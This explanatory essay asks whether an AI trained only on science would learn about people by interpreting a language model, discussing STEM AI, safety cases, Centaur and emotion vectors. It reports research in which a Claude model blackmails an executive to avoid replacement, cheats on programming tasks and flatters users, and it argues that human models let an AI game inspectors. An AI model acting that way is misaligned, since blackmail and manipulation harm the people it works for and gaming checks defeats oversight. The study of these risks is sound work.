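# Whether studying language model internals teaches an AI interpreter about humans

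## Why some researchers would keep a scientific AI ignorant of people

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that know mathematics, science and engineering but nothing about people. They reason that a system that cannot predict how people think would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. Such a system might be trained on physics, chemistry and formal proofs, without ever processing a letter, a news story or a joke. Its operators might then give it the file that makes up a language model, an AI that learned to produce text by predicting the next word across a vast amount of human writing, and ask it to explain how the model works.

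Files of this kind are easy to get. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI put its flagship model online in November 2026 for others to run. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine what the model does.

Interpreting a language model can be posed as a problem in applied mathematics, that of finding structure in trillions of numbers and a known sequence of operations. Training on human writing produced those numbers, so a good part of their structure presumably reflects what people say, want and believe. An AI that worked out all of this structure might gain the knowledge of people that its designers had withheld.

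### The case against modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, set out the reasons for keeping an AI ignorant of people. Much safety research at the time instead tried to teach an AI what people want by having it learn from their approval, stated preferences or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant called what an AI learns this way a human model, and they also used the term for attempts to imitate other parts of human thinking. In a slightly wider sense, a *human model* is any representation inside an AI that lets it predict how people think, choose or react, whether or not anyone meant the AI to have it.

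In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an advanced AI has to design a transit system for a new city. The operators first test it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data from an invented city and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the operators should build one depends a good deal on what the AI knows about the people checking its work. If the AI has no model of humans, its designs probably look good because they are good, but an AI with such a model may have aimed partly at winning the inspectors' approval.

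Bayes' rule makes the point sharper. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the inspectors". Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

Knowledge of the inspectors raises P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design passes. Suppose one candidate design in ten is good, and good designs always pass. If one bad design in twenty also passes, a design that passes is good with probability 0.69. If half the bad designs pass, that probability drops to 0.18, and passing is only weak evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence, because a human model raises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the AI's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, whose mark is then a weaker measure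 of how well the student knows the subject.

Some of the problem remains even if the AI is ignorant of people. When operators reject designs whose flaws they notice and then rework the AI, over many rounds they select for flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but think the pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas an AI with a model of humans can optimise against its inspectors every time it runs.

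They also worry about implementation mistakes. If a team has a sound theory of safe AI but implements it badly, the team is better off if the system knows little about human preferences, because the worst outcomes depend on that knowledge. An AI that pursues human values with a sign error would work against everything people care about, while the same error in an AI that solves abstract puzzles seems far less dangerous. Even if an AI encodes human values correctly and cares about them, outsiders can threaten what it values in order to control it. An AI with a good psychological model of its operators could also infer what mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions, which would help it manipulate them. Human modelling, they write, is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error might be enough to turn modelling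 into manipulation.

The remaining reasons apply mainly if modelling a person means running something like a person. *Mind crime* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation, and a detailed enough model of a human might be such a being. Modelling people might also produce unexpected agents, meaning parts of the system that pursue their own goals. People pursue goals, so predicting them can involve searching over things that also pursue goals. Kumar and Garrabrant thought the extra risk from unexpected agents was small.

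Garrabrant later added a reason to do with oversight, and neither author presented the 2019 list as decisive. They gave nearly as much attention to the difficulties. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and human thinking may be the best template for some of the work people want from AI. Tasks also carry information about people. Even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever devised it, and a transit system is designed for people to use. An AI that does useful work will therefore probably always know something about people, and the practical question is how much it knows and of what kind. That depends heavily on its training data. Both authors expected an AI raised in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

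### STEM AI and microscope AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this idea into a training plan he called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which inspect the model's inner workings, to make sure it is not thinking about anything else. The system could work out how proteins fold or develop nanotechnology, but it would lack the complex models of human behaviour that make an AI good at tricking people.

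Hubinger did not think ignorance of people would by itself make an AI safe. He wrote that the best science-only AIs, if developed far enough, would probably acquire instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, that put them at odds with humans. A system that considers only its own sandbox could also build other systems that consider the world outside it. He hoped that keeping an AI ignorant of people would make these failures easier to prevent, partly because a model that represents agents such as humans is more likely to become an agent itself.

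The plan's drawback, he wrote, is that STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work", which means work on getting AI systems to do what people want. The guarantees of a science-only AI depend on its not thinking about humans at all, so it can't think about how to align AIs with them. None of the other ten proposals in his overview has this defect. He feared that a science-only AI would produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. He suggested that the AI might help by working on whole-brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain on a computer, though he doubted how much this would help. That work also seems to conflict with keeping the AI ignorant of people.

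Interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, looks like a better way around the restriction. Most alignment research has to consider what humans want at some point, but analyzing a network seems to require only linear algebra and statistics. A science-only AI might be very good at it. If it could do this work while staying ignorant of people, it would contribute to alignment, and its operators could trust its reports more than those of an AI that knows what they want to hear.

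Another proposal in the same overview shows why this may not work. In *microscope AI*, developers train a model to predict data they want to understand, and use transparency tools to check that it only predicts and does not plan. They then study what the model has learned about the data and use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves, without ever deploying the model as an agent. The idea came from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an earlier essay that gives Hubinger's reading of Olah's thinking, uses the example of Google Translate. Users normally get only translations from it, but a microscope would also give them all the linguistic knowledge stored inside it. The essay says the insights might guide action through a human "or in some automated way", so another AI could study the model instead of a person.

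Olah (2015) had described the underlying idea years before. *Visualizing Representations* compared a neural network to a telescope. People learn something about the instrument by watching how it magnifies the sky, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". In one example, a network that had learned to predict which words occur in a passage assigned each English Wikipedia article a position in an abstract space, and Olah mapped a random sample of the articles. Most fell into a few large regions, among them sport, music, films and living species. The size of the sport region surprised him until he considered how many athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons have their own articles. By looking at a network's representations, he had learned something about what people write down. He went further and suggested that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the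 data it works on".

That last claim is a conviction about networks in general, and a few maps do not establish it. But if it is even roughly right, it conflicts with STEM AI. Language models are trained on human writing, so an AI that studies one closely would also be studying people, while its operators rely on it to know nothing about them.

### What the interpreter would be looking at

In this section, the *interpreter* is the AI that does the studying, and the *target model* is the language model it studies. The interpreter works on the target model's *internals*, meaning its weights and activations. *Weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. A single unit in a layer often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for *features*,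 which are directions or patterns in the activations that track some property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as comparing two numbers.

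Researchers have several tools for finding features. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen property, say the grammatical role of a word or the gender of a person, from the activations. Whoever builds a probe needs labelled examples, and so must already have the concept. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second, simpler network that converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

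‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that does the rebuilding. The opening term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the other, whose weight is λ, penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of z becomes a candidate feature, and researchers usually name it by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

An interpreter that knows nothing of people could not build a probe for sarcasm, because it has no examples of sarcasm and doesn't know that sarcasm exists. It could train a sparse autoencoder and get many thousands of unnamed directions, one of which might track sarcasm. But to collect the activations for training, it would have to run the target model on some input, and the natural choice is human text.

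Present methods give only partial explanations. Barez and colleagues report that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal role, and that a circuit may capture just a fraction of the computation behind a behaviour. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's much larger ambition, which is something like running a compiler backwards to turn a network into code that people can read and that is faithful to the original, even if it is as long as the Linux operating-system kernel. An interpreter that listed a few circuits would probably learn little about people, but producing the whole program would mean handling, in some form, everything the target model knows.

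### Ignorance as a safety case

The harm in this depends on what the operators were relying on. Engineers in dangerous industries record this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out how an AI developer might write one. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1 per cent. It can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that the AI is trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

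An *inability argument* begins with a red team, people who play the attacker and list the ways the AI could cause a disaster. They devise harmless proxy tasks that any AI capable of those strategies should be able to do. The developer then trains the AI on these tasks, to rule out hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. The AI must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI that cannot develop a biological weapon until it has trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and inferred the steps it was missing. An interpreter that spends months studying a language model's internals could similarly learn how to manipulate people.

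The *ignorance safety case* argues that an AI is safe because it knows too little about people to deceive or manipulate them. A proxy task might be predicting how an operator will react to a message. The case does not fit perfectly under inability, since Clymer and colleagues reserve that label for AIs that would be harmless with every restriction removed, and a science-only AI with an internet connection could read about people. It depends on keeping certain material away from the AI, which makes it partly an argument from control. Clymer and colleagues also classify a related strategy as control: erasing dangerous knowledge from a model and checking that the model does not relearn it. They rate this strategy as weak to moderate, because persuading a developer to help does not depend on any particular fact, and removing the skill of persuasion might damage the model's reasoning in general.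 A science-only AI would not need to have the skill removed, provided that it does not gain it anyway from reasoning ability and scientific knowledge.

Ordinary inability arguments are becoming harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and later ones would not, because more capable systems eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. One of the case's three arguments is that the agent lacks the scheming ability to sabotage a company's code, and the paper predicts that future versions of the case will drop that argument. Much of the appeal of a science-only AI is that an inability argument might still hold for a very capable system, since the developer withholds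 knowledge of people without limiting general ability. But because the argument depends on that ignorance, it is fragile if the AI can learn about people from its scientific work.

The worry about interpretability then comes to an argument with four premises:

1. Language models contain knowledge about people.
2. Explaining a language model in depth transfers that knowledge to the interpreter.
3. What the interpreter receives is usable knowledge of real people.
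4. The ignorance safety case needs that knowledge to be absent.

If all four hold, a science-only AI that explains language models in depth can no longer be considered safe on the grounds that it is ignorant of people. *Leakage* here means whatever knowledge about people reaches the interpreter in this way.

Some of the premises are more secure than others. A system that predicts human writing very likely holds some information about the writers, though a store of facts about people is different from a working model of how they react. The claim about transfer depends on what "in depth" requires. An engineer can explain how a hard disk stores files without reading any of them, but it is unclear whether a neural network separates its machinery from its contents in the same way. Olah's maps give some reason to doubt the claim about usability. He could interpret a plot of words because he could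 hover over each point and read the word. Without the labels, he wrote, the plot was "essentially useless", and a viewer could say at most that the data was probably not random. An interpreter with no knowledge of language or people might be stuck with a plot like that, or it might be able to work out the labels. The safety case would surely still hold if the interpreter discovered that people write a great deal about sport, but it would be much less likely to hold if the interpreter gained a good account of how people come to trust someone.

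The science-only interpreter is hypothetical. Today's leading models learn from human text. Anthropic, for example, lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. Systems that describe another model's activations in words are typically language models too, and often start as copies of the target, so they already know about people. Nobody can yet have an AI ignorant of people study a language model and then test what it has learned about its operators, so the evidence on each premise has to come from theory and from experiments that only partly resemble this case.

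## What language models contain about people

Learning the population of France from a language model would not make a science-only AI more dangerous. For the argument to work, premise 1 must therefore be stronger than the claim that language models contain some knowledge about people. That knowledge can be divided into four kinds. *Facts* concern particular people and societies, such as who founded a company or which country a city is in. *Psychological regularities* are patterns in how people in general choose, remember and feel. *Social knowledge* covers norms, roles, and what other people believe or feel in a given situation. *Tactics* are ways of persuading, pressuring or deceiving someone. Knowledge of tactics would weaken the ignorance safety case most, but researchers have much less evidence on it than on facts, choices and emotions.

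A model's behaviour can show that it holds some piece of knowledge, but not in what form. A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the model may never use that information. Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. Researchers learn more by intervening on the activations. In *steering*, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes to match. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an accurate probe for an emotion shows that the information is present, but not that pushing the activations along the probe's direction will change the emotion in the text.

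### Facts, and the space for them

Chatbots' answers about historical figures are behavioural evidence that they hold facts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for facts in the internals of six base models, which are models straight after their initial training on text, and of the assistants that developers made from them by further training (*post-training*). The models read pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, such as which country the Indian city of Bokaro is in. Even when the statements were negative ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"), probes separated true from false with few or no errors in every model. Several of the base models still answered badly when asked.

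A model's size limits how many facts it can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies for *Physics of Language Models* (2024), put the limit at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and arrived at about 3.6 bits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives

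8 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 16 × 10⁹ bits = 2 gigabytes

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

If the same rates held for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, it could store between 700 gigabytes and 1.26 terabytes.

These are upper limits on everything the model stores. Information about people shares that space with grammar, programming languages, chemistry and football scores, and neither rate shows how much of the space it takes up. The number of gigabytes also doesn't measure danger. A date of birth within the past century takes about 15 bits to specify, so 2 gigabytes would hold roughly a billion of them without the names, and they would be nearly useless for manipulating anyone. A general rule about how people respond to flattery might take up far less space and be much more useful for that.

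### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to turn a language model into a general predictor of human behaviour. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, trial by trial. The collection, Psych-101, records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that range from gambling on machines with unknown odds to tests of memory. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model with 70 billion parameters, further on Psych-101, scoring it only on the words that stood for a person's response. To make the resulting model, Centaur, they kept the original weights fixed and trained only small added matrices amounting to 0.15 per cent of the model's parameters.

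Nine in ten of the participants went into training and the rest into the test. The measure was the average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(choiceₜ),

where T is the number of responses and p(choiceₜ) is the probability that the model assigned to what the person actually did, given everything in the session up to that point. Lower is better. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with specialised models from psychology, each made for a particular type of task. They also tested it on experiments that were missing from Psych-101. One was a familiar decision task in which magic carpets replaced the usual spaceships, another a gambling game with three options, and another a set of logic questions based on a law-school admission test.

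| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-option gambling game | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

On the familiar experiments, Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64 per cent, against 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison is a little unfair to the specialised models, because psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately.

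For premise 1, Llama's scores matter more than Centaur's. Centaur was trained on millions of human choices from Psych-101, in a form that ordinary language models don't get, so its success partly reflects knowledge that Binz and colleagues added. But Llama without this training came close to models that psychologists had designed to predict human choices. The matrices added to make Centaur also show how compact such knowledge can be. They contain about 105 million parameters, enough to store 26 to 47 megabytes at the rates above, and when combined with a large language model they improved predictions in every experiment.

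Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute why. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a person's tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur beat the specialised models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, and did worse than those models on some tasks when the history of choices was removed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. A model that followed instructions would have answered J every time, but Centaur kept predicting the participants' real choices, better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of the four, it still did so when given only the list of keys that people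 had pressed. It lost accuracy in every altered condition, so it made some use of the text.

Predicting a person's next choice from their record is also easier than generating a realistic series of choices from scratch. Namazova and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats the last choice, which predicts most of a person's choices correctly but picks the same option forever when run on its own. They tested Centaur on a game in which one machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch within several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs never did. Unmodified Llama behaved more naturally, even though it is worse at predicting choices. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur showed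 little of the human pattern in a gambling task that tests how people explore, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration when Centaur ran the same task on its own. The two groups measured different aspects of the behaviour, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Others object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nobody subjected it to severe tests and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave implausibly. O'Grady's (2025) news report in *Science* describes critics' findings that Centaur recalled too many digits and produced superhuman reaction times. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it a fallacy to infer a human-like mechanism from human-like output, like concluding that an aeroplane is a kind of bird because it flies. They found that other recent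 language models, given a description of one of the tasks but no training on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur.

These criticisms weaken the case for Centaur as an account of cognition more than they weaken premise 1. For safety purposes, a human model only has to predict people, and Da Pelo and colleagues' finding suggests that ordinary language models can already do a fair amount of this. Centaur's failure to generate realistic sequences is more relevant, because planning a deception over weeks would require the longer forecasts it got wrong. But an AI manipulating someone in conversation can read each reply before writing the next message, so predicting one step ahead might help it a lot. Most of these experiments record people making choices for points, and none shows how a person comes to trust a colleague.

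Binz and colleagues also studied internals, using the models' activations to predict brain scans of 94 people doing one of the decision tasks. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that models without the special training can also match brain activity closely, and that such a correlation may only reflect the task that people and model share. Nobody changed an internal representation in either comparison, so the scans don't show whether the matching activations contributed to Centaur's predictions.

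### Emotions

The internal evidence is clearer for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its activations on every story. For each emotion e they computed

vₑ = (average activation in stories about e) − (average over all emotions),

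and then removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The resulting *emotion vectors* respond to meaning and not only to vocabulary. In a message from someone who reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the message itself is cheerful.

The vectors are also arranged roughly as psychologists find when they ask people to rate emotions. The direction along which they vary most runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Another main direction tracks how intense or arousing an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues were not particularly surprised, since they expect that much simpler statistics of word use might contain a similar arrangement. If so, an interpreter would not need deep insight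 into the model to find the arrangement, but would still have to work out what it represents.

Changing these representations changed the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and added emotion vectors to its activations while it read some of the options. Adding the "blissful" vector made the model more likely to choose an activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely followed how strongly each vector had correlated with the model's preferences before steering.

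Other researchers have found emotion representations in a range of models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that these representations keep a consistent direction across layers, datasets and languages, and that shifting them moved the model towards the chosen emotion. The average shift was about 50 per cent in Hindi, the weakest language. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in all nine models it covers, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, though the effect sizes it lists are for changes in activations, not in the text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found that steering emotions also affected reasoning, safety and agents' behaviour over several steps. A stronger emotion did not always have a stronger effect, a pattern they compare with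 established theories of human psychology.

### What other people believe and feel

A classic test of social understanding is to ask what someone believes about an event they did not see. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how three language models, with 14 to 405 billion parameters, handle such questions. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither can see the other. The question is what Carla believes her container holds.

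Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance, and stores the labels for a character and an object alongside the drink that belongs with them. When the question names Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the matching entry and identify the second drink as the answer. It then retrieves the word "coffee" from the story. If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model creates another label and uses it to update the observer's beliefs with what the other character did.

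To test this account, they ran the model on a second story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned, and copied the activations at the final position into the run about Bob and Carla. Copying late in the 70-billion-parameter model, after layer 56, changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the word had already reached the final position. Copying between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink mentioned in the original. The model should give this answer if the copied activations mean "the first drink" and it then looks up that drink in the original story.

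Changing the representation changed the answer in a very specific way, which is strong evidence that these models track beliefs with an organised procedure. But most of that procedure is bookkeeping that would work as well for recording which part of a computer program can read which file. The part specific to people is mainly the rule that they don't know about things they haven't seen, and the researchers' instructions to the model already stated part of that rule.

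Language models also represent who feels what. Using conversations written to test this, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion directions for whoever is currently speaking and a nearly independent set for the other person. The same directions applied whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or two unnamed characters. The model's representations also reflect expectations about roles. When a user wrote in frantic excitement, the "calm" vector was inactive during the message and became active as the assistant began its measured reply.

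These vectors follow the emotion that matters at each point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no reliable sign of a lasting record of one character's emotional state, which is relevant to operators, who might reasonably worry about a system that estimates its user's mood. A classifier they trained to detect such a record identified hidden emotions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, and they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The experiments did not look for stable traits of a user, such as age, education or political views. The steering experiments mostly used vectors that resemble those for the current speaker, so they don't establish what happens when someone alters the model's estimate of the user's mood.

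### Pressure and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues also give some of the best internal evidence on tactics. In one test, the model plays an assistant at a company and learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it. Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair that he is desperate to hide. The test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised that the scenario was a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. With a large amount of "angry" added, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which gave away its leverage over Kyle.

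The "desperate" vector seems to affect how readily the model uses a tactic it already has. It presumably does not encode how to blackmail someone, since it also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks. The model's behaviour is better evidence for the tactic itself. In one unsteered run, the model wrote Kyle an email that mentioned "sensitive personal information" about his situation and suggested discussing alternatives to the restrictions. To write that email, the model had to identify what Kyle feared, connect it to a decision in his power and word the threat so that it could later be denied. Sofroniew and colleagues did not locate the representations responsible for any of these steps.

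Flattery shows a similar pattern. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model agree with users more, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely explained coincidence and selective memory. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user to see the paintings as "a profound gift". Here too, the experiment changed how far the model went to please someone but didn't locate its knowledge of what pleases people. Trials that measure whether models change real people's minds give more direct evidence of persuasive skill, but they don't examine the models' internals.

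### More inside than in the answers

An interpreter could learn more from a model than any ordinary user could if the model represents things that never appear in its answers. In a small example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the model cheated in every run when they added the "desperate" vector during a programming task that could not be solved honestly. Its written reasoning showed no emotion, so someone who read only the text would not have seen the state that drove the cheating.

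Laubrock had the same six base models and their post-trained versions classify German texts as written by a human or an AI. Given one text of each kind, a typical probe of the models' activations ranked the pair correctly about 83 per cent of the time for short chat messages, 97 per cent for newspaper articles and more than 99 per cent for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance or worse. The post-trained version of Qwen3 8B ranked a pair of newspaper articles correctly only about 24 per cent of the time, so the features marking a text as human pushed its answer towards "AI". On average, post-training made the models' answers less accurate.

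The internals therefore held more than the answers revealed, but an interpreter would not necessarily have gained much from them. A simple classifier that counts words did at least as well as the probes, scoring 89 per cent on the chat messages, so anyone with labelled examples could have got the information from the texts themselves. A probe trained on newspaper articles also tended to get the chat messages backwards, so the probes had not found a general concept of human writing.

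The statements about cities are a better test of hidden knowledge, because the wording of "Bokaro is not in China" doesn't reveal whether it is true. The models must have learned the facts from their training data, but several of the base models failed to use them when they answered. Post-training corrected the answers in this case, so someone using the finished assistants could get the same facts by asking. Looking inside would then help only an interpreter that works on base models, and Laubrock's probes found the hidden knowledge only because the researcher had already labelled the statements as true or false.

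## How much of that knowledge a full explanation of the model must carry

Premise 2 is that explaining a language model in depth transfers the model's knowledge of people to the interpreter. Whether it does depends heavily on what "in depth" means, because researchers use "reverse-engineer" for several different tasks.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps for understanding an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. It counts knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if that knowledge lets someone predict the network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or achieve some other practical goal with it. These two standards can require very different amounts of knowledge. An engineer might suppress an unwanted behaviour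 after finding a single direction in the activations, but predicting what the model will write after any text would take close to all the knowledge the model contains.

### Four depths of explanation

An explanation of a model can go to four depths. The shallowest, *layout*, describes the model's parts and how they connect. The second, *algorithm*, describes the operations those parts carry out, and the third, *meaning*, describes what each feature stands for. An explanation reaches the deepest level, *prediction*, when someone who has only the explanation can predict the model's output on new human text. The distinction between algorithm and meaning comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates algorithmic interpretability, the study of the procedure a system executes, from representational interpretability,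 the study of what its internal states stand for.

A hypothetical circuit makes an apology more likely after an accusation. When Dana says to Luis in a story, "You told them, didn't you?", the circuit raises the probability that Luis's reply begins with "I'm sorry".

At the level of layout, the interpreter finds a component in layer 20 that takes in one direction, u, from earlier layers and adds another, v, which affects the output. This teaches the interpreter nothing about people, because the same description could apply to a circuit that closes brackets.

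The algorithm is more informative. Whenever u was active in the last quotation and a new quotation has just opened, the component adds 2 to the scores of a handful of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. Language models turn scores into probabilities exponentially, so this multiplies the odds that one of those tokens comes next by e², or about 7.4. The interpreter now knows of a regularity and how strong it is. People produced the regularity, but an interpreter that knew nothing about people could not tell it from a rule of punctuation.

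At the depth of meaning, the interpreter learns that u tracks one person blaming another and that v tracks regret. It now knows a small piece of psychology, that people often apologise when someone accuses them. But a list of active concepts doesn't show what the model represents with them. Chalmers points out that *kill* and *humans* are both active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, blame and regret might be active because the model expects Luis to apologise or because it represents that he should. Chalmers argues that safety work needs to identify a system's goals and its beliefs about the world, which takes more than a list of concepts.

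A science-only AI would probably not use words like "blame". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and intended use. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into a structural portion, which depends only on the model, and the portion needed to match its parts to human concepts. An AI that explains a model for its own use could skip the matching and keep a private symbol for u. Premise 3 concerns whether such a symbol can be knowledge of real people.

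Prediction requires much more knowledge of humans than the other depths do. The explanation has to give the probability that Luis apologizes in a story the interpreter has never seen. He might instead deny everything, make a joke or accuse Dana of something worse. What he does depends on whether he is guilty, whether Dana is his boss or his daughter, who else is listening and what sort of story it is. An explanation that got these probabilities right across a wide range of new text would, for most purposes, be a model of humans.

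An explanation can reach a deeper level without reaching the shallower ones, though. A copy of the weights, for example, predicts the target model's output perfectly without explaining what any feature means.

### An upper and a lower bound

Call the facts about people H, the training text T, the weights W, and everything that the interpreter retains from its study E. Suppose that H affects E only by way of the text and then the weights:

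H → T → W → E.

The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

I(H;E) ≤ I(H;W) ≤ I(H;T),

where I is mutual information, in bits. Processing a message can lose information about its source but cannot add any. The interpreter therefore cannot learn more about people than the weights contain, and the weights cannot contain more than the training text revealed.

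This upper bound is true but does little to reassure operators. The weights of the largest open models can hold hundreds of gigabytes, and a small fraction of that would be enough for a good account of how people react to pressure. The bound also assumes that the weights are the interpreter's only source. If the interpreter also runs the target model on some human writing X, the theorem guarantees only that I(H;E) ≤ I(H;W,X), and the interpreter might learn more about people from the writing than from the network.

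The explanation E cannot carry more bits than it contains. A report of 30 pages, with 3,000 characters to a page and 8 bits to a character, holds at most 720,000 bits. Keeping E short therefore tightens the bound on what readers learn from it, but the interpreter that wrote it may have learned far more in the process.

A lower bound comes from asking what an explanation must contain in order to predict text. A predictor's *loss* is the same average negative log-likelihood that Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur, here taken over tokens and measured in bits. Let L₀ be the loss of an ignorant predictor on human text, and L_M the loss of the target model. Now give the ignorant predictor E and nothing else, neither the weights nor a chance to run the model. If its loss falls to L_M + ε, where ε is the cost of whatever the explanation gets wrong or leaves out, then E has supplied

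L₀ − (L_M + ε) = L₀ − L_M − ε bits per token.

With illustrative values of 10 for L₀, 3 for L_M and 1 for ε, this comes to

10 − 3 − 1 = 6 bits per token.

A loss of 10 bits corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 1 in 1,024, and a loss of 4 bits to a probability of 1 in 16. By lowering the loss from 10 bits to 4, the explanation makes the right token 64 times as probable. To do this, it must carry a lot of information about human writing, whatever notation it uses. At the depth of prediction, premise 2 is therefore more or less guaranteed to hold for knowledge of text.

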